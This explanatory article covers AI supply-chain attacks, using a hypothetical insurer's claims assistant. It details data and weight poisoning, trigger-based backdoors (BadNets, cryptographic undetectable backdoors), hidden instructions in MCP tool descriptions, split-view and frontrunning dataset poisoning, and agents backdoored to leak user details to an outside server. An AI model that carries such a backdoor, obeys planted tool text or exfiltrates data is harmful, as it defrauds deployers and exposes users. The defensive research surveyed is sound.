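# Upstream Suppliers as Adversaries: Compromised and Malicious Providers of AI Models, Data, Labels and Tools

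## Who supplies an AI system, and when a supplier counts as an adversary

An AI supply chain is the set of people and organisations whose work goes into an AI system that someone else runs. Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most download one, adapt it with data they have bought or collected, and connect it to software that lets it look things up or take actions. A *supplier* is anyone who provides a model, dataset, label, tool or software package that another organisation builds into its AI system. The *deployer* is the organisation that assembles these parts and runs the system.

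Ordinary software has long relied on outside suppliers and been exposed to attacks through them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that AI systems inherit the weak points of the software supply chain and add dependencies on data collection and scoring, and on other people's models and plugins. The added parts are harder to inspect. Nobody can read a trained model line by line the way an engineer can read a software package.

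### One insurer and its suppliers

A hypothetical insurer wants its claims department to have an AI assistant to read each claim, look up the policy, recommend payment or further review, and write to the customer.

The insurer starts with an *open-weight model*, one whose weights (the numerical parameters set during training) anyone can download, run and modify. It downloads the model from a *model hub*, a public site such as Hugging Face that hosts models and datasets. Besides the weights, the downloaded folder may contain code for running the model and a *chat template*, a short script that formats every conversation before it reaches the model. The publisher could have altered any of these.

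The folder may also have come through more suppliers than the insurer thinks. To save on hardware, the insurer might pick a *quantized* copy, which stores the parameters at lower precision, and a stranger may have made that copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite results in which an attacker exploits common quantization methods to make a model that looks benign at full precision but is harmful once quantized. The insurer might also bring in another supplier by attaching an *adapter*, a small file of extra parameters (often of the LoRA type) that changes the base model's behaviour.

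Next the insurer buys a dataset of old claims, each labelled with the correct decision, for *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular use. A vendor that wanted claims from one repair garage to go through without questions could plant examples in which any claim naming the garage is paid. This is *poisoning*, the planting or altering of training examples or labels so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The result would be a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the *trigger*. Here the trigger would be the garage's name, but it can also be a style of writing, a date or a situation. The vendor may well have suppliers too. If it had another model write some of the example decisions, the insurer's fine-tuning is partly *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs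 of another, and the claims assistant could pick up that other model's faults.

A contractor then supplies *preference labels*. Its staff compare pairs of draft letters and mark the better one. The insurer uses these judgements to train a *reward model*, which scores the assistant's answers during further training. The contractor never works on the assistant directly, but it influences what counts as a good answer, and it could consistently mark letters that recommend the garage as better. Vassilev and colleagues note that this stage of training may deliberately draw on many people, so the insurer might not know who did the judging.

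Finally, the assistant uses two *tool servers*, programs that offer an AI agent actions such as sending mail or querying a database, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One of the insurer's servers searches policies and the other sends letters. Their operators supply a description of each action and, whenever the assistant uses it, the results. They can change either without the insurer downloading anything new, and the operator of the mail server handles every letter that passes through it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre likewise notes in its guidance that plugins may handle data or act on the user's behalf. An *agent skill*, an installable package of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do, raises similar concerns.

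A careful insurer would keep the *provenance* of each part, a record of who made it, from what, and through which steps. It might also keep an *AI bill of materials*, a machine-readable inventory of the models, data and software in the system. These records help the insurer locate a bad part in its system once somebody has identified it, but they don't show whether the vendor of the claims data was honest.

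### Code, text and weights

The garage has several ways to get its payments, and they differ in what the insurer could find by checking its deliveries.

An AI component can carry ordinary malware. Some formats for storing weights are in effect small programs that rebuild the model when somebody loads the file, and such a program can also do other things, such as copy the password to the claims database. Code shipped with a model carries the same risk, as does a tool server on the insurer's own machines.

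Vassilev and colleagues explain that generative models take data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker who controls a document or web page can steer the system without interacting with it directly. They call this indirect prompt injection. Tool descriptions can be used the same way. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes malicious MCP servers that leak sensitive data by hiding instructions in their tool descriptions, and observes that the agent cannot tell such a server from a legitimate one. The insurer's mail server could include a line in its tool description telling the agent to treat one garage's claims as already approved, and the claims handlers would normally never see it.

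A model's weights can also carry malicious behaviour. A poisoned dataset has no effect until the insurer trains on it. Training then changes the weights slightly, leaving no suspicious file or sentence to find in the model. Laboratories have studied this route more than any other, but it has the fewest documented cases in practice. Nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate weight backdoor in a major developer's release.

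| Part | As code | As text | As weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded base model | Model code, or a weight format that executes | Chat template | Backdoor from the publisher's training |
| Fine-tuning dataset | A loading script, if it ships with one | Only if the insurer puts examples into prompts | Poisoned examples, after training |
| Preference labels | No | No | Skewed reward model, then a skewed assistant |
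| Tool servers | Any program the insurer installs | Descriptions and results | No |

A file scanner is suited to the code column because it looks for known malicious patterns and flags formats that can execute. It does less well on text. It can read a chat template, but it has to classify plain English sentences as hostile or harmless, and a tool server can send new text long after the scan. It finds nothing in the weights. Vassilev and colleagues say that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks but that poisoned models call for new methods, and that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they often can open-source software.

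Chu makes the general point more strongly, claiming to prove that a control at one layer of an agent system has zero power to detect an attack confined to another layer. The claim covers only confined attacks, and Chu also stresses that real attacks cross layers. For the insurer, a clean scan is evidence about malware but almost no evidence about the garage.

### Thompson's compiler and BadNets

The worry about compromised suppliers dates back at least to 1984, when Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a tampered compiler in his Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler is a program that turns human-readable source code into something a machine can run. Thompson's version added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. It also recognised when it was compiling a new copy of itself and put both tricks into the copy.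 He could then delete the tricks from the source code and they would still carry over into every later version, so someone who read every line of the source would find nothing wrong.

The problem is worse for a downloaded model, which has no source code in this sense. The nearest equivalent is the training data and procedure, but few developers of large models publish key details of their data.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, carried the problem over to neural networks and posed the two situations that deployers still face: paying somebody else to train a model, and downloading a trained one to adapt. In their outsourced-training setting, the user sends the trainer a network design and accepts the result only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a target *a\**. The malicious trainer therefore has to meet two conditions:

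1. The backdoored model's accuracy on the user's held-out data is at least *a\**.
2. For every input *x* that contains the trigger, the model returns a label *l(x)* of the attacker's choosing, different from the one that an honestly trained model would give.

Nothing in the user's test bears on the second condition, because the held-out data contain no triggers.

Gu and colleagues met both conditions with a detector for US traffic signs. They added copies of training images with a small sticker on the sign and a false label. When the trigger was a yellow square sticker, the model classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. The model's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the added images. The researchers then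 photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In the download setting, a hypothetical victim takes the US model and retrains it on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model retrained from an honest one. On images with the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the model with the honest origin. The backdoor therefore survived retraining, but it now lowered accuracy instead of reliably switching one label to another.

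Amplifying the neurons that respond to the sticker by a factor of 20 reduced accuracy on stickered images to 45.1%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version, which also cut accuracy on clean images to 68.3%, a drop that a careful buyer might notice. The experiment also favored the attacker because the victim retrained only the last layers and left the earlier ones, which contained the trigger detector, unchanged. That was common practice for image models in 2017, but a deployer who retrains every layer would be a harder test for the attack.

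### Malicious, compromised and careless suppliers

A *malicious* supplier deliberately builds harm into the part it supplies. A *compromised* supplier is honest, but an attacker has gained access to its accounts, build system or sources. A *careless* supplier has no attacker inside it, but it ships the wrong file, skips its checks, or passes on someone else's bad part without checking it.

An attacker can compromise what a supplier provides without breaking into the supplier. Dataset publishers sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the data, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and host malicious content at the listed addresses. The attacker never touches the publisher's systems, and the list remains correct.

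The insurer could receive the same backdoored base model from any of these suppliers. A fraudster might train and publish it. An intruder might swap the weights on a respectable developer's download server. A hobbyist might take the fraudster's model, fine-tune it to write better letters, and upload the result in good faith. The model may behave identically in all three cases, and no test on the file can reveal its publisher's intent.

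Gu and colleagues found a real instance of this ambiguity in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained image models, with 39 models on offer. Its listings could include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, so that users could check that their download matched. Twenty-two of the listing pages had no hash. For one well-known model, Network in Network, the hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on the page mentioned it, so apparently no user was checking. The researchers guessed that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. They are probably right, but an intruder who replaced the file would have left the same mismatch.

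Intent still affects what the deployer should do next. If an intruder swapped the file, a clean copy from the same developer solves the problem, but if the developer is the fraudster, neither a fresh copy nor anything else the insurer took from that source can be trusted. Digital signatures, which Gu and colleagues recommended for model collections, expose tampering between the publisher and the user, but a malicious publisher can sign its own backdoored model and the signature will be valid.

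The design of the system should therefore depend on what a supplier could change, since the insurer may never learn what the supplier wanted. Vassilev and colleagues advise treating models as untrusted components and building the application so that attacker-controlled output can do only limited damage. The insurer could cap the payments that its assistant approves alone, which would limit how much the garage could take, whoever planted the behaviour. However, an assistant with no authority saves little work, and the advice doesn't help the insurer choose between vendors.

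### How the standard lists file these attacks

In the NIST taxonomy, the chapter on supply-chain attacks against generative AI covers data poisoning and model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call the other supply-chain risks critical, but they limit adversarial machine learning to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, which excludes malware in a model file. The taxonomy covers hostile tool text in its chapter on indirect prompt injection, so a security team that read only the supply-chain chapter would miss most of what the insurer's tool servers could do. The index at the front lists only model poisoning under supply chain, but since June 2025 the publication page has carried a notice of an error on the index's first page.

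OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, defines the category more broadly. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025) covers third-party models and data as well as ordinary code flaws, and identifies LoRA adapters from hubs as a new risk. According to SC Media, the category also includes unclear licensing terms, which are a legal problem rather than an attack. SC Media reports that the 2026 edition ranks supply chain fourth and lists data and model poisoning separately. According to Invicti, a security vendor, the poisoning entry also covers subversion of fine-tuning. The insurer's purchased dataset could therefore fall under either entry, so two auditors could reasonably classify the same fraud differently.

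OWASP's separate list for agents, released in December 2025, has an entry that fits the tool servers much better. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Explained* summarises the entry's scope as third-party tools, data sources, connectors and dependencies that are compromised, malicious or impersonated. Including impersonation is useful because the insurer may have chosen an honest supplier but connected to somebody else using its name. The summary doesn't mention careless suppliers. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04* stresses that the entry is about parts an agent loads while it runs, such as prompt templates and tool descriptions, which a fixed inventory of components cannot capture.

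MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, treats supply-chain compromise as a way for an attacker to gain initial access, with separate entries for software, data and models, among others. This suits investigators reconstructing an intrusion, but a catalogue of attackers' actions does not naturally cover suppliers' carelessness.

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) sort attackers by what they can reach, a scheme they checked against all three frameworks. Their "supply-chain adversary" tampers with model files, packages, plugins and tool manifests. Someone who influences training or preference data is a "corpus/data adversary", and someone who provides adapters or fine-tuning data is a "fine-tuning/adaptation adversary". Under this scheme, the insurer's contractor is not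 a supply-chain adversary, and its data vendor fits both of the other categories. Procurement law also has its own definition of a supply-chain risk, so a count of "supply-chain attacks" means little unless the person counting says which scheme they used.

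## Mathematical results on backdoors that cannot be detected

A buyer can look for backdoors that a file scanner would miss in a model's weights, by running the model on thousands of cases or by studying the weights. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would go undetected in any such testing unless the tester could break widely trusted cryptography. Each proof covers a particular kind of model and tester, so the conditions matter to a buyer as much as the conclusions.

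Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the word "undetectable" a precise meaning. They compare the honest training procedure that a client ordered with a tampered one that also produces a secret key for the supplier. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *A*,

|Pr[*A* accepts an honest model] − Pr[*A* accepts a backdoored model]| is negligible.

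"Efficient" means the test's running time grows only polynomially with a security parameter *n*, roughly the length of the key. "Negligible" means the gap eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in *n*. A *black-box* tester can only submit inputs and read outputs, while a *white-box* tester also has the full architecture and weights.

### A loan classifier with a secret key

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. In a toy version, the classifier reads each application as a string of bits with three parts. The part *w* holds what a loan officer would care about, such as income, address and the amount requested. The bit *y* could record whether that amount in cents is odd or even. The string *σ* is a few hundred bits spread over details that nobody reads closely, such as the cents in a year of bank transactions.

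The supplier also needs a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. Whoever holds the private signing key can produce a signature on any message. The public verification key lets anyone check a signature but doesn't help them make one. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The supplier trains an honest classifier *h*.
2. It generates the two keys and keeps the signing key.
3. It delivers a modified classifier *h′* with the verification key built in. For each application, *h′* checks whether *σ* is a valid signature on *w* and *y*. If so, it approves the loan when *y* is 0 and rejects it when *y* is 1. Otherwise it gives the same answer as *h*.
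4. A customer whom the bank would refuse pays the supplier, who sets *y* to 0, signs that customer's *w* and *y*, and explains which cents to change.

Any application on which *h′* and *h* disagree must contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an application without the signing key would have forged a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can plant this kind of backdoor in any model if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most modern cryptography depends). The bank's accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor, for the same reason as in *BadNets*.

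A backdoor triggered by a plain password would also pass the accuracy test. In a simpler version of the construction, the classifier splits the input into *n* groups of bits and compares the parity of each group with a secret pattern, which a random application matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With *n* = 128, a tester who tried a billion random applications a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of hitting the trigger. But anyone who opened the network could read the pattern, and anyone who saw enough doctored applications could work it out. A signature covers one particular *w*, so a customer who has bought an approval cannot use the signature to get a friend's application approved. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*.

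The signature check is undetectable only to a black-box tester. An engineer who studied the weights might notice a verification circuit beside the classifier, although the researchers showed that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep. The scheme also needs room in the input for the signature. If the bank rounded every figure to whole dollars before passing it to the model, the toy signature would disappear. The supplier could move the signature to larger digits or add error correction, but the changes to the application would then be easier to notice.

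Fine-tuning is less useful than rounding. The bank has no example with a valid signature, so its data provides no training signal against the hidden check. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a supplier can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent (the standard training method) never changes it. A buyer who tried to adapt such a model would probably notice something was wrong, because it would not improve however long the training ran.

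### Backdoors in the starting randomness

The white-box result in the same paper is much stronger, but it covers a narrow class of models. In a *random Fourier features* model, the trainer draws vectors *g₁* to *gₘ* at random from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), leaves them fixed, and trains only the final weights *wᵢ*:

*h(x)* = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) )

The malicious supplier draws the vectors from a distribution that looks like the same bell curve but has a hidden periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding the key to an application shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the sum, which flips the decision. Distinguishing the two distributions is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers use to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser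 and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. It relies on the hardness of *sparse PCA*, the problem of telling random noise from noise that varies slightly more along a hidden direction involving few coordinates.

The supplier runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that audited the training code and every record in the dataset would therefore miss the backdoor.

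These models are far simpler than anything a deployer is likely to download, though, and the key is easy to steal. The trigger is one fixed vector, so anyone who sees an application before and after the trigger is added can subtract one version from the other and reuse the difference. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that in the ReLU version the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice-based version an attacker without the key can do better than the supplier can with it, so the tampering stays hidden but gives the supplier no special power.

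### Deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a supplier can plant a backdoor in certain deep networks that even testers with unlimited computing power cannot detect. They assume that the inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range and that the first layer is a frozen random matrix, which compresses *n* inputs into *m* numbers. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The supplier plants a secret vector *z* such that *x* and *x* + *z* produce nearly the same output for any input *x*. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody else can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are that close.

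Such a backdoor could help someone get an altered input past a model that should notice the change. Unlike the loan backdoor, it doesn't let the supplier choose the decision. The guarantee is also looser than "undetectable" might suggest, because the tester's possible advantage is about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs (*n*) into 100 numbers (*m*), the advantage could be about 0.1.

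*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on architectures used in practice, including Vision Transformers. The attacker takes a trained image classifier, adds a faint, sparse signal to its last layers, and masks the signal with random noise. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on the CIFAR-10 image set. Accuracy on clean images fell by roughly 1.5 to 8 percentage points, and the larger drops might worry a careful buyer. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some configurations but not reliably.

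They also claim a proof, based on sparse PCA, that no efficient test can find the backdoor. The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has the same kind of noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that this noisy copy is not the original model and that ordinary training does not produce weights like its own. The objection seems right to me as a practical matter, since a buyer who could get the original weights would just compare the files.

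Eggen and colleagues built backdoors for image models by amplifying a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture, but don't prove, that detecting these backdoors is intractable. They also argue that every trained network contains exploitable directions of this kind, so an attacker only has to find one. But their attack changes the output layer to amplify the direction, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training creates a working backdoor by itself.

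### Language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectable backdoors to general neural networks by assuming that honest suppliers scramble their models before release, to protect trade secrets or private training data. The scrambling uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a cryptographic technique that rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

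The supplier converts the trained network into a logical circuit, adds a hidden check, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The check runs part of the input through a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a string twice as long, and compares the result with a stored string. In the backdoored model, the supplier generated the stored string from a secret seed. If the stored string were truly random, almost certainly no seed would produce it, so the check would never pass and the circuit would behave exactly like the honest one. An efficient tester cannot tell a pseudorandom string from a random one, and obfuscation hides the difference between circuits that behave identically. The tester therefore cannot tell the backdoored model from an honest model that has been obfuscated.

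For a language model, the trigger has to fit into text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a method for hiding a binary code in a prompt. They suggest deliberate typos as an example, with a standard spelling for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. If the code is correct, a second, malicious model inside the first takes over. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe obfuscation of this kind as far from practical. Developers of open-weight models do not ordinarily release obfuscated circuits, so an obfuscated model would itself look suspicious.

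Eggen and colleagues describe a more direct 2024 construction by Draguns and others, in which the attacker compiles cryptographic functions into modules of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. No efficient tester can then elicit the hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights. The construction falls short of white-box undetectability because a tester may still be able to recognise that something is hidden there, which could be enough for a deployer to reject the model.

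### A supplier who controls only the labels

The insurer's vendor of claims data has much less control than the publisher of its base model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on what a supplier can do through labels alone. If *m* labelled examples are enough for a training procedure to learn a secret rule for recognising triggers, a defender with *m* labelled examples of its own can run the same procedure and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. An attacker therefore cannot use labels to teach a model a rule that the defender could not learn from the same number of labelled examples.

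Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when recovering the rule amounted to solving a hard lattice-type problem.

The vendor could still plant the garage's name as a trigger, since that rule is easy to learn. The theorem also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, which the insurer probably won't have until the fraud comes to light. It covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover suppliers who tamper with weights or randomness, or vendors who craft the training inputs around a secret key.

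### Catching the trigger as it arrives

Even if nobody can tell that a model has a backdoor, a deployer might be able to recognise a triggered input when it comes in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker picks an original function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x\** from that distribution.
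3. The attacker builds a function *f\** that gives a different answer from *f* on *x\** but agrees with *f* on all except a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to say which.

Their defence trains a fresh model on a small sample of the suspect model's answers, runs it on the incoming input, and repeats this many times. The defender rejects the input if most of the fresh models disagree with the suspect model. This works when ε is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the class of functions can fit. Their proof sketch puts the chance of failure at no more than about 15*d*ε. With *d* = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, that is 1.5%. If *d* is a million times larger, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, which is a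 problem for large neural networks.

The defence may also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For small decision trees, the defender only needs to check whether the input ends up unusually deep in the tree. They also proved that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of polynomial size. They leave open whether shallow circuits can be defended.

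The random trigger matters here because an attacker who could choose *x\** could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Real fraudsters do choose their triggers, however. The garage, for example, would choose its own name.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares defences that clean a model whether or not it has a backdoor to washing hands without first checking for germs. The paper starts from an old trick for repairing faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. At least one of the three answers is wrong at most about 45% of the time, so repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes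 an error very unlikely.

The same idea works on a purchased model if the true answers have a suitable structure. If the correct credit score were close to a linear function of an applicant's details, the bank could query the model on random, typical applicants and combine the answers into a score for the real applicant. The bank would never rely on the model's direct answer for that applicant, which the supplier may have corrupted to favour a particular customer. The supplier also could not corrupt the answers for typical applicants without lowering the accuracy that the bank can measure.

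This improves on the remedy in the 2022 paper, which averaged the model's answers over noisy copies of the same input. A supplier that knows how much noise the bank adds can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen applicant's. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, but they assume that the correct answers come from nature.

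Their guarantees apply when the true function is close to linear or polynomial, or belongs to a family of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that good answers from a language model have any such structure. The simpler the true function is, the easier it would have been for the buyer to train a trustworthy model without the supplier. Cleaning is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than learning from scratch.

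### What a clean test result is worth

If a test accepts honest and backdoored models equally often, passing it should not change anyone's mind. A bank that gave its supplier a one-in-a-thousand chance of having planted an undetectable backdoor should still say one in a thousand afterwards. By the same reasoning, the theorems give it no grounds for raising the figure. They establish that such backdoors can exist in certain models, and the bank's estimate of whether this supplier would plant one has to come from elsewhere. A fraudster facing a bank that tests only for accuracy would have little use for cryptography anyway. (Empirical detectors, which look for cruder backdoors, are a separate matter.)

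The bank could instead ask for proof of how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss protocols in which the supplier proves that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. In their white-box backdoors, the supplier tampers with the random numbers used in training, so the bank would also have to supply those numbers or have several servers generate them jointly, which is secure if at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The approach suits only a bank that knows exactly what training it wants and is renting hardware to do it. A deployer that downloads a finished model has not agreed on an algorithm or data with the publisher, so the publisher has no agreed training to prove it carried out.

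## Experiments with poisoned training data

The supplier in those proofs trains the whole model. Most attackers would control much less, perhaps a few web pages that a developer's crawler collects, or a small part of a purchased dataset. Since 2023 researchers have measured how much data such an attacker needs, and in most of their experiments a very small amount was enough.

### Changing a dataset after its curator has listed it

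Earlier work on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could get bad examples into a large dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider can do this without access to the curator's systems.

The first attack is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. Carlini and colleagues call it *split-view poisoning*, because the curator and later users see different content. LAION-400M lists about 400 million images with captions, and controlling 0.01% of them, about 40,000 images, would have cost $60 a year. A newer dataset, COYO-700M, took nearly a year to collect, and by its release date domains hosting 0.1% of its images had already expired and were on sale for less than $1,000 in total.

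Someone who buys a domain can change the images it hosts but not their captions. To test whether changing images alone could poison a model, the researchers replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on it. With 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test with the same number of replacements, a safety filter flagged a chosen image as explicit more than 90% of the time. The researchers also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

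Their other attack, *frontrunning*, targets Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which start on fixed dates and go through the articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made shortly before an article is copied stays in the snapshot, even if a volunteer reverts it on the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes, and they estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. They based this estimate on past edit records, without making any edits themselves, and ignored bans and limits on how fast one account can edit, so a real attacker would probably achieve much less. Of 35 other language editions, 22 looked easier to poison than the English one.

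The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had already used the first attack. In one older dataset they found one domain whose owner and images had both changed, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M.

A curator can publish a hash of every image so that users can discard any that have changed, and the curators of six datasets did so after the researchers contacted them. But this also discards images changed for ordinary reasons, because websites often resize and re-encode pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a strict check would have discarded more than 60% of those still online. For Wikipedia, taking snapshots of articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a single badly timed edit. Both defences,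 like signatures on models, work only if the publisher is honest.

### A fixed number of documents

Studies of poisoned language models used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. One study from 2024 assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the *pretraining* data, the body of mostly web text on which developers first train a model. If the percentage were what mattered, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is true. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others.

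The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model saw about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio of data to model size. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect using *perplexity*, roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicated visibly broken output.

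With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200.

Suppose the corpus has *T* tokens and a poisoned document averages *L* tokens (1,680 in this study). An attacker who needs a fixed share *p* of the corpus has to place *pT*/*L* documents. An attacker who needs a fixed number of documents *N* has to control only a share *NL*/*T*, which shrinks as the corpus grows.

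| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 500 billion (hypothetical) | 10 trillion | about 6 million | 0.0000042% |

The last row is calculated rather than measured, because the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. It is also unclear why adding clean text doesn't weaken the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may roughly cancel the dilution, but the two effects may not balance at every scale.

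A second set of experiments tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger, by continuing to train an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. The share of poisoned data varied from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. But the attack required more poisoned examples when each batch (the examples used for a single update of the weights) contained many of them, perhaps because the model has to go through a certain number of separate updates. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

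The fine-tuning results are closer to the insurer's situation. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when they came with a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to plant this backdoor. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. They also cite a 2023 attack in which about 100 poisoned instruction examples taught a model to treat arbitrary phrases as negative. Other researchers have planted backdoors through preference labels. An insurer worried about one vendor's claims could not protect itself by adding many clean claims from other sources.

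A backdoor that produces gibberish would make a service useless to anyone who entered the trigger, but it would not get a garage's fraudulent claims paid. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. They also put the documents into the corpus themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the developer's crawling and filtering, and might have to publish far more than 250 for 250 to be included.

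### Poisoned agent traces

Developers often train agents on *traces*, step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies three ways an attacker could plant a backdoor in such an agent. The attacker could sell the developer poisoned traces, publish a base model that already has the backdoor, or act through the environment in which the developer collects its own traces.

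When the trigger appeared in something the agent read, the hidden behaviour was to leak the user's details or goal to an outside server and then carry on with the task. The agents were open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They were tested on τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent uses tools, and on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites.

| Entry point | Attack success on τ-Bench | Attack success on WebArena |
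|---|---|---|
| Bought traces | 97.1% with 100 poisoned traces (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 poisoned samples (1%) |
| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | Above 90% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | 100% with 200 poisoned samples (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned samples (2.3%) |

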